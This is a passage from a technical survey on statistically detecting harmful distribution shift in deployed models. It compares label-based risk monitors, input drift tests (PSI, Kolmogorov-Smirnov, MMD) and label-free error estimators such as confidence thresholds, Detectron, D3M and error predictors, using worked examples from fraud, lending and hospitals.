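All these tests need labels, which are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas but estimate the risk from a few true labels and many that a second model supplies:

$$\hat R=\eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(\hat R_{\text{labelled}}-\eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

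A tilde marks a risk computed from the second model's labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on them. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and a second model marks 12% of a chatbot's 15,000 answers as wrong. On another 1,000 answers, it marks 11% as wrong and people mark 15%. The second model therefore understates the error rate by about four percentage points, and adding these to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

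The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if that model is poor. But the method needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. A bank could not use its investigators' findings, because investigators check only the riskiest cards. The monitor must also set $\eta$ from earlier data.

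The savings in labels so far are modest. Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In an image task, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while the test that used only true labels needed until about step 800. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) never raised an alarm in this experiment. In a question-answering task, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labels-only test. With GPT-4.1 as a better second model, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the labels-only test's delay after the crossing by about a third and saved about 80 labels.

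In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the usual 5%. A stricter setting would lengthen the delays. Using the second model's labels loosens the bound, because the combined estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. If the second model is inaccurate, a fixed $\eta$ can make detection slower than it would be with true labels alone. An adaptive $\eta$ mostly avoids this by relying less on that model.

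### Proof of harm or proof of safety

A test that has raised no alarm has not shown that the model is safe. Suppose an overseer will accept an error rate of up to 10% and finds 12 mistakes in 100 labelled predictions. The one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound has a radius of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times100}}\approx0.12$$

The lower bound is therefore about zero and the upper bound about 24%. A monitor that raises an alarm only on proof of harm would not raise one, because the lower bound is under 10%. A monitor that lets the model run only on proof of safety would stop it, because the upper bound is over 10%. A tighter method for a single look gives bounds of about 7% and 19%, which would not change either decision. If the overseer wants to look after every label, the bounds have to be wider. One of the time-uniform Hoeffding bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use has a radius of about 0.14 after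 100 labels.

The number of labels needed to tell whether the error rate exceeds the limit depends on how far the true rate is from that limit. If the model errs 12% of the time, the Hoeffding lower bound needs about 3,700 labels to pass 10%. To prove safety, the gambler can instead bet that the error rate is below the limit. Timans and colleagues describe this reversed test for data whose distribution stays fixed. With well-chosen stakes, a model that errs 5% of the time would pass after about 180 labels, while one that errs 9% of the time would need more than 5,000. In practice, a model close to its limit may never be proved either safe or harmful.

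Whether to require proof of harm before withdrawing a model or proof of safety before keeping it depends on which mistake would do more harm. A music service can reasonably keep its model until there is proof of harm, because keeping a faulty model for another week does little damage, while withdrawing a good one needlessly gives listeners worse recommendations. A hospital that uses a model to choose which patients to check for sepsis should require proof of safety, provided it has a sound alternative. If the alternative is to check nobody, withdrawing a model that errs 12% of the time could do more damage than keeping it.

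*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes tests for both purposes, one to detect a drop from the performance measured before release and another to show that a system still meets its specification. One overseer may need both. The bank could keep its current fraud model running until harm is proven, but let a retrained model go live automatically only if the upper bound is below the limit. When the evidence meets neither standard, the overseer can pay for more labels and have people review the riskier decisions in the meantime.

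Proof of safety also goes out of date. If labels take a month to arrive, today's bound describes last month's purchases, and under drift it may no longer hold. An overseer who requires such proof must therefore keep renewing it and have a rule for what to do when the labels stop.

### Harm hidden in an average

A model can pass either kind of test and still perform badly for a small group, just as DDM could miss the harm to the bank's students. With a tolerance of five points, a group that makes up less than 5% of cases can never justify an alarm on its own, because overall error would rise by less than five points even if the model got every case in the group wrong.

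Larger groups can also be harmed without anyone noticing. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average but by 15.4 in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. Unless the group's share differed greatly between the hospitals, accuracy for everyone else hardly changed. The cause was a count of emergency visits that the two hospitals extracted differently. After the researchers corrected it, they no longer found a significant drop from the change in inputs.

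The average can also change when the model has not become worse for any group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) resampled screening data to change the mix of patients. In one dataset, a slight increase in the share of women aged 80 or over quickly lowered the proportion of cancers that the model found. An overseer who saw only the overall figure might retrain the whole model, when the model was already worse for these women and there were now more of them.

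An overseer has to know which groups matter before monitoring them. Age and sex are obvious choices, but *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found larger performance gaps in chest X-ray and skin-lesion models when an algorithm grouped similar images than when researchers used recorded patient details. Such searches can also find groups on which a model performs badly only by chance. Singh and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to find a suspect group and the rest to test it. They also have experts set a minimum group size and a tolerance in advance. Their test still needs a lot of data. With 8,000 labelled cases from before the shift and 8,000 from after, it detected one simulated change in $P(Y\mid X)$ within a subgroup only 56% of the time.

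In the betting example, it took about 68 labels to prove that an error rate of 20% exceeds a limit of 10%. If the bank continuously monitors 20 groups and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the gambler for each group must reach €400 instead of €20, which takes about 135 labels. The bank then needs 2,700 labels if it samples every group equally. If it labels purchases at random and the smallest group makes up 1% of them, it needs about 13,500 labels to get 135 from that group.

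## Alarms based on changed inputs

A monitor can check inputs for change as they arrive, long before any labels are available. It compares a recent batch with a reference set, usually the training data or records from a period when the model worked well. Common methods are the population stability index, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to tell old records from new. They all measure change in the input distribution $P(X)$, not the model's error.

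### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether current loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. The monitor divides an input, or the model's score, into $k$ bins. If $q_j$ is the share of reference records in bin $j$ and $p_j$ is the share of recent ones, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

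A bin adds nothing if its share has stayed the same, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. For the hypothetical bank's purchase amounts in December, the calculation might look like this:

| Purchase amount | Reference share | December share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20 | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| €20 to €50 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| €50 to €200 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Over €200 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
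| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.151 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. December's 0.151 therefore calls for an investigation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis and calls them arbitrary. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that people apply them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss shifts.

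The thresholds ignore batch size. If nothing has changed and the reference set is much larger than the batch, chance alone gives an average PSI of about $(k-1)/n$, where $k$ is the number of bins and $n$ is the number of records in the batch. With ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, which is above the threshold for an investigation. With 10,000 records, it is 0.0009. Potgieter and colleagues conclude that the thresholds prompt too many rebuilds in small portfolios and too few in large ones, where many borrowers can change bins without triggering an alarm.

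The PSI is infinite if a bin has records in one set but none in the other (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). An overseer who compares PSI values from two software tools should check how each tool handles empty bins.

### Statistical tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, takes sample size into account. For each value $z$, it compares the share of reference records at or below $z$ with the share of recent ones, and finds the largest gap:

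$$D=\max_z\left|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{now}}(z)\right|$$

In the December table, the gap is 15 percentage points at both €20 and €50. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits amounts better than categories such as types of shop.

With enough data, however, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no change, although few lenders would care about half a percentage point.

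The KS test examines one column at a time, so it can miss a change in how columns combine. Suppose large purchases used to happen by day and small ones at night, and the two then swap. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall spread of amounts and the overall spread of times stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this because it compares whole records. It uses a similarity score $\kappa$ that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart:

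$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are reference records and $b$ and $b'$ are recent ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result differs from zero only by chance. To allow for chance, the monitor shuffles all the records into two random groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the test is slow on large batches.

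A classifier test trains a separate classifier on half of the old and new records to tell which set a record came from, then tries it on the other half. If the classifier beats guessing by more than chance would explain, the inputs have changed. It can also pick out the records most typical of the new data for a person to examine. A disadvantage is that training uses half the records, which is a problem when there are few.

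In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, to which they applied ten kinds of shift, such as noise, rotation and the removal of one class. The best method ran a KS test on each of the output probabilities of a model trained for the original task, which requires no labels for the new images. It detected 47% of the shifts given 100 images and 70% given 1,000. The classifier test detected only 21% given 100 images but 51% given 1,000. MMD did best on compressed versions of the images, where it detected 43% and 61%. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were much harder to find, and the best method detected a quarter of them given 100 images.

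### Why the size of a shift does not measure harm

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts that were easy to detect. In one case, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other. The tests told the two sets apart, but the model classified the new photographs about as well as the old. In another case, the training and test images of a standard digit collection differed because the sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right. The difference had a p-value below one in a billion but did not hurt the model.

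To judge harm, they took the images that the classifier test most confidently identified as new, obtained their true labels and checked the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. But accuracy can be much worse on the most unusual images than on the whole batch, so the check may exaggerate the harm. It also can't start until someone supplies the labels.

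A shift can be large and harmless because a model doesn't use everything in its input. If the fraud model ignores the last digit of the receipt number, no change in that digit can alter a prediction. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an exact case of this inside two chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers $h$, from which its last layer computes the outputs $Wh+b$. The researchers added a vector $\delta$ to every image's list, chosen so that $W\delta=0$. The outputs then stay the same, because

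$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$$

An MMD test on a compressed version of the lists raised an alarm in all six trials, while one on the outputs raised none.

In a second, exploratory experiment with two other models, they did the reverse and made the smallest change to the lists that would raise every output by a fixed amount. The four larger changes made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and each set off the alarm on the outputs but not the alarm on the lists. A monitor on a model's internal numbers can therefore miss a harmful change as well as react to a harmless one.

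The study's other results only partly support watching the outputs alone. Badea and colleagues applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and altered brightness, and used each signal to try to predict the harm without labels. The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities became. But the MMD signal from the lists best predicted the loss in the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The two main models also fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so this ranking of signals may not hold for a good clinical model.

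The PSI can also be higher for a harmless change than for a dangerous one. Suppose the processor that reports amounts in cents handles a tenth of all purchases. Nearly all of these then fall in the top band, and the four shares become 36%, 27%, 18% and 19%. The PSI is 0.067, less than half of December's. Under the usual thresholds, the bank would investigate its harmless Christmas trade and ignore a fault that could corrupt the next retraining.

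A much smaller shift can do harm if it crosses the model's decision boundary. Suppose one purchase in a thousand is a theft, and the model flags the thefts at €21 but not at €19. If all the thieves lower their charges from €21 to €19, the model misses every theft, but the PSI is only about 0.000006.

Input monitors also miss real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In *What Changed?* (2026), a classifier test detected covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every change in $P(Y\mid X)$ on two standard test streams.

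### False alarms from many tests

A monitor that tests every input each day gives chance many opportunities to cause an alarm. If a model has 14 independent inputs and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx0.51$$

Testing 14 inputs daily, each at a limit of 0.05, would raise a false alarm on about 15 days in every 30, and testing 100 inputs would raise one nearly every day. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so the limit for each of the 14 inputs becomes $0.05/14\approx0.0036$. The daily chance of a false alarm then falls to about 5%, or one or two days in 30. However, the monitor then needs a larger shift or a bigger batch to detect a real change in one input.

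Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over simulated months with no drift. Each day's batch was a random sample from a census dataset with 14 inputs, and Singh repeated every 30-day run with five random seeds. The PSI, with ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, gave these results:

| Records per day | Average days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
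| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Chance variation explains the first row, since an average PSI of 0.18 is just below the threshold and any one of 14 inputs can cross it. It doesn't fully explain the second row, because the usual approximation for the PSI's variation predicts about seven alarm days at 100 records, not 29. Rare categories may explain the difference, since their bins are often empty in a small batch. The number of daily records needed to make the PSI usable therefore depends on the data, and 200 shouldn't be used as a general rule.

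The printed results don't support Singh's further conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. For the KS test, MMD and a third test, the counts with and without the correction are identical at every batch size. The KS test averaged at most 0.4 alarm days in 30 even in the rows labelled uncorrected, where 14 independent tests should have given about 15. This may be because the software had already applied the correction. Bonferroni is the default setting according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, the manual page for the KS test in a library that Singh lists. MMD tests all the inputs at once, so it doesn't need a correction for the number of inputs.

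To test whether the detectors could find a real change, Singh also gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years, using 200 records a day. The KS test raised an alarm on 90% of days in the drift period and PSI on 84%, but MMD with default settings never did, probably because a change in one column of 14 has little effect on the distance between whole records. An overseer who expects faults in single columns should therefore not rely on MMD alone.

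Real systems are likely to produce more unnecessary alarms than these simulations because weekends and holidays also change the inputs. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays removes some of these alarms. The number of alarms matters because people who receive them too often may begin to ignore them.

### What input alarms can catch

The main advantage of an input alarm is speed. The currency fault moves the cumulative share of purchases by up to nine percentage points. With 1,000 purchases a day and a large reference set, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 4.3 points, so it would probably detect the fault on the first day. If the labels take 30 days, an alarm on the error rate would come a month later, after many nightly retrainings on faulty data.

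Input alarms can also reveal changes that a measure of accuracy misses. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. A model checked the X-rays for 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Its average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with a finding above those without it, hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. But an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs raised an alarm, though with a delay.

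The alarm may have been useful even though measured performance held up. The 14 labels didn't include COVID-19, so the score didn't measure how well the model served patients with the new disease. Software had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such labels can become less accurate when the patients or the way doctors write changes. However, the researchers ran the test repeatedly without correcting for the number of tests, which makes any single alarm weaker evidence.

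Kore and colleagues also describe how a change in patients can make a hospital's accuracy checks misleading. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and each month the hospital labels 90 men and 10 women to match its past mix of patients. The measured error is 9.2%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true error is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. An alarm on the patients' sex would alert staff that the sample needs to change.

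The tests were much less sensitive to some groups than to others. With 4,000 images in each set, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. With only 500 images, the test missed even a large increase in the share of men. A small hospital might need months to collect enough images, and by then the alarm would have lost much of its advantage over labels.

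A later study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), links some input alarms to measured harm. It used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks, and monitored the model's outputs with an MMD test, without labels. The monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. It also detected none for the pandemic as a whole, though it did for April 2020.

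Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after alarms during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. That gain is implausibly large, since guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so it is poor evidence for retraining automatically after an input alarm. A better first response is to use the alarm to decide when to pay for new labels and measure the model's performance again, as Kore and colleagues recommend where labels are expensive.

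## Estimating error before the labels arrive

Input alarms show how far the data have shifted, but an overseer mainly wants to know how often the model is now wrong. Several methods estimate this without labels, using the model's confidence, the disagreement between models, or a second model that predicts errors. These estimates can arrive weeks before the labels, but each depends on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm.

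### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a fraud model approves every €15 purchase at a petrol station. Last month one in a thousand of these purchases was fraudulent, and this month one in ten is, although they are as common as before and look the same. The model's error rate on them has risen a hundredfold with no change in its inputs.

Without labels, no monitor can detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that leaves $P(X)$ the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) explains why. A monitor without labels computes some statistic $T(X)$ from the inputs, even when it uses the model's predictions and confidence, because the model computes those from the inputs too. If $P(X)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of $T(X)$, whatever happens to $P(Y\mid X)$, and neither more data nor a better statistic would help.

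Even when the inputs do change, their new distribution doesn't determine the new error. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an overseer who knows the old $P(X,Y)$ and the new $P(X)$ exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only with further assumptions that fix the new $P(Y\mid X)$.

For example, suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default, and the lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, so it is wrong 10% of the time. Of the defaulters, 80% had recently missed a payment elsewhere, compared with 20% of the other borrowers and 26% of borrowers overall. The overall share with a missed payment then rises to 38%. Two kinds of shift could produce these same unlabelled data but lead to different default rates. If missed payments have become more common but borrowers with and without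 them are as risky as before (covariate shift), 13% will default. If defaults have become more common but defaulters and other borrowers each miss payments as often as before (label shift), 30% will default.

The methods below work around this limit by making different assumptions. Confidence methods assume that a given level of confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy. Disagreement methods assume that the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. Error predictors assume that the model still makes mistakes on the same kinds of cases as before.

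### Confidence methods

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. A calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence on new cases is then an estimate of its accuracy on them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average as long as the confidence is calibrated for current data.

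The same idea gives estimates of other measures. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes confidence-based performance estimation, a method in the open-source library NannyML. If $p_i$ is the calibrated probability that purchase $i$ is fraudulent and the model flags purchases at or above a threshold $t$, the expected numbers of caught and missed frauds are

$$\text{caught}=\sum_{p_i\ge t}p_i,\qquad \text{missed}=\sum_{p_i<t}p_i$$

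Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and four purchases have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The model flags the first two, which should contain 1.5 frauds, and passes the other two, which should contain 0.3. The estimated share of frauds caught is 1.5 out of 1.8, or 83%, and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so an overseer first has to adjust their probabilities to match results on labelled data. A single adjustment for all cases may not be enough. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing confidence methods do poorly when one class is rare, as is common in medical images, and fits a separate adjustment for each class. Fraud is also rare, so a bank should check the estimate for fraud cases separately.

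Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, does not use the probabilities at face value. It first finds a confidence threshold on labelled old data such that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. The estimated error on new data is then the share of new cases below the same threshold:

$$\Pr_{\text{old}}(s<t)=\text{error}_{\text{old}},\qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{now}}=\Pr_{\text{now}}(s<t)$$

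Here $s$ is the model's confidence or a similar score. If the model gets 80 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, the overseer sets the threshold so that 80 of those cases score below it, say at 72%. These 80 need not be the ones the model got wrong. If 150 of the next 1,000 cases score below 72%, the estimated error is 15%.

Garg and colleagues found these estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and text benchmarks that included artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old datasets, and groups missing from the training data. This is good evidence that one threshold often carries over to new conditions, but the impossibility result means that it must fail for some shifts.

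Fraud can easily produce such a failure. If thieves add a thousand small purchases a day that the model scores as almost certainly genuine, its average confidence rises and the share of cases below the threshold falls. Both error estimates then fall, even though the bank is losing more money.

### Disagreement methods

Models that agree on the training data can disagree on new cases for which that data doesn't settle the right answer. Detectron, a method by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, looks for such disagreement by training a second model to match the deployed one on the training data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on a new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the second model can't disagree much without also getting old cases wrong. Detectron raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with the level on old cases held out from training. It needs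 no new labels, but it requires keeping the training data and training another model for every batch.

D3M avoids this extra training. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, build the deployed model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It takes a batch of old cases held out from training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores.
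2. It computes how often each set disagrees with the model's main predictions and keeps the highest rate.
3. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn what rates are normal.
4. It does the same for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal ones.

The monitor draws each case's prediction separately, so the disagreement mainly reflects the model's uncertainty about each case. This makes D3M closer to a confidence method than its theory suggests, and a batch of confident mistakes would produce little disagreement.

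Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with known harmful shifts. A heart-disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary moved to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. An image classifier received new photographs chosen to resemble a standard test set. A cancer detector trained on tissue slides from three hospitals moved to another hospital, whose slides looked different. With the allowed false alarm rate set at 10%, the monitors detected these shares of the harmful batches:

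| Dataset and method | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| Photographs, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Photographs, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Tissue slides, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue slides, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

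D3M's detection rate varied widely around these averages. With 20 heart patients, its standard deviation across ten training runs was 28 percentage points. The results also somewhat overstate how well D3M would work in practice. The researchers counted only runs with few false alarms on unshifted data, and they chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, which an overseer can't do before a shift has happened.

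These datasets contain only harmful shifts, so they can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 inputs, including age, diagnoses, and the first 48 hours of test results and vital signs. In one experiment, the model trained on older records and then ran on each later half-year up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell. D3M, set to a 5% false alarm rate and using batches of 200 patients, raised few alarms, unlike some other detectors.

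In the other experiment, the model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and the researchers then mixed in more and more patients over 85. Fewer than 1% of the younger group died within 14 days, against almost 8% of the older group. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change, but so did every other method, including ordinary input tests. A simple check on patients' ages would probably have been enough. The stronger evidence for D3M is therefore that it raised no alarms over time, but that result comes from one dataset. The practical gain would also be small here, because the hospitals learn within about two weeks whether each prediction was right.

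The proof of D3M's theoretical guarantee assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which rules out real drift. It also counts a shift as harmless only if no model that fits the training data well disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. A shift can fail this condition without causing any mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region where it is still always right. Another boundary fits the training data equally well but gives different answers in the new region, so a disagreement monitor may raise an alarm. Such an alarm shows that the training data don't determine the answers for the new cases, but the deployed model may still be getting them right.

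The opposite failure can occur when the deployed model is poorly trained. Other plausible models then already disagree with it on old data, so the disagreement has little room to rise. Nguyen and colleagues show that the detection rate can then fall to roughly the false alarm rate, however many new cases there are.

### Error predictors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. Predicting the error may be easier than the original task if the errors are concentrated in a few groups. In one experiment, a model for classifying celebrity photographs did badly on men with blond hair. A second model can predict many of the mistakes by recognising such photographs.

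The method splits labelled data that the first model didn't train on into two parts. It trains the error predictor on one part and uses the other to set two thresholds, one for what counts as a high true error and one for how high a predicted error must be to raise a flag. It searches for the pair of thresholds that catches as many high errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

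Suppose the predictor correctly flags 8% of the calibration cases as high errors and wrongly flags another 2%, for a total of 10%. Once the model is in use, the total rises to 15%. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 13% must now be true high errors, compared with the 8% the predictor caught before. The monitor uses a confidence sequence to put margins around these figures and raises an alarm when the rise exceeds the margins plus the tolerance.

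The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags don't become more common after a shift. When the researchers checked this with true labels, it held in about half of the shifts. In the other half, false flags became more common, though often by less than one percentage point. An overseer could allow for such an increase with a larger tolerance, but can't measure it without labels. The monitor also misses real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the flagged share stays the same.

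Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on four tabular datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, home-equity credit and health. They removed some groups from the training data and gradually reintroduced them in the deployment data, which produced 7,273 shifts. A version of the test that used the true errors classified 2,971 of these as harmful. On average, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts without labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. The share of harmless shifts that set off an alarm was lower, at about 7%, if these averages hold for all the shifts together.

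The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. Because a poor predictor may still rank cases well, the method counts flagged cases instead of averaging the predicted errors. When the researchers put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it detected 67% of the shifts that were harmful by its own measure, and 41% of its alarms were false.

The method did less well on natural shifts. Using US census records, the researchers trained an income model for each state on data from 2014 and applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms came an average of about 430 records after the shifts it detected. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some missed shifts may have mattered little.

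Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on the health data:

| New cases | Harmful shifts detected, error predictor | False share of alarms | Harmful shifts detected, Detectron | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 2% | 96% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 63% | 2% | 98% | 60% |
| 8,593 | 74% | 4% | 98% | 60% |

The first 1,300 cases contained no shift, but Detectron still raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials with 100 cases and in 1,493 of 1,700 with 1,000. The error predictor raised none. A correctly calibrated test should not raise alarms on most unshifted batches, so the set-up may explain some of Detectron's false alarms. The comparison also comes from the researchers who developed the error predictor. Still, the result suggests that an overseer should try a disagreement monitor such as Detectron on plenty of unshifted data before relying on it.

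### Proxy signals in fraud and lending

Two papers from April 2026 test simpler proxies, signals that stand in for the missing error rate. Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* uses 590,540 online card purchases made over 182 days. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days, and a monitor then tracked three proxies over five later windows: changes in the inputs, changes in the model's scores, and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov altered the data and counted a detection when a combined score, partly based on these proxies, differed enough from its value for unaltered data. The true labels were available to measure the damage as F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are real frauds and runs from 0 to 1.

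| Artificial change | Windows where the proxies reacted | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Less noise, with some labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The input proxy was a poor guide to harm. It peaked in the first window with added noise, when F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The score and uncertainty proxies hardly changed in that window and changed more later, as F1 slipped, so they tracked this small loss better. But both changed more under noise alone than under noise combined with flipped labels, which lowered F1 far more. When only the labels changed, all three proxies had the same values as on the unaltered data.

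Relabelling cut the share of frauds by a factor of about 17, from 3.4% to 0.2%, and F1 fell by about the same factor, to 0.008. The model may still have caught the same proportion of the remaining frauds, with F1 falling because a larger share of its alerts were false. The experiment confirms that the proxies can't detect a change in labels alone, but it doesn't show how well a model would perform when thieves adopt new methods.

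Solozobov's other paper covers 1,370,742 loans made between 2008 and 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans stayed in use without retraining, and four proxies tracked its inputs, scores, uncertainty and confidence. Without any artificial change to the data, the combined alarm reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. When Solozobov flipped the outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, no proxy moved. Adding noise to the inputs did move the proxies, but in the 2013 data the uncertainty and confidence signals fell slightly, as they would if conditions had become more normal.

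The loan study doesn't report the model's error, so we can't check its eight years of critical alarms against actual damage. The alarms may have been justified, since lending changed greatly after 2008 and the share of loans in default rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But when an alarm stays at its highest level for eight years, an overseer can't use it to tell which year needs attention.

### What an estimate can justify

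Suppose a monitor runs once a week and harmful drift is present in 5 weeks out of 100. If the monitor detects 74% of harmful batches, as D3M did with 50 photographs, and raises false alarms in 10% of the other weeks, it will give about 3.7 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms will be true. Still, harmful drift is more than five times as likely after an alarm as before it, so there is good reason to buy labels or check more often.

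The same alarm is a weak reason to withdraw a model, since withdrawing it would be a mistake in most cases. A hospital might reasonably pause a model on suspicion if it could switch to a safe substitute with almost no disruption, but the ease of switching would then justify the decision more than the estimate does.

Retraining also normally requires labels from the new conditions. If the bank retrains on the labels it already has, it will get much the same model. It could give more weight to old purchases that resemble the new ones, but this is safe only if $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed, and the bank can't tell that from the alarm. Once the bank has enough new labels to retrain, it can also use some of them to measure the error directly.

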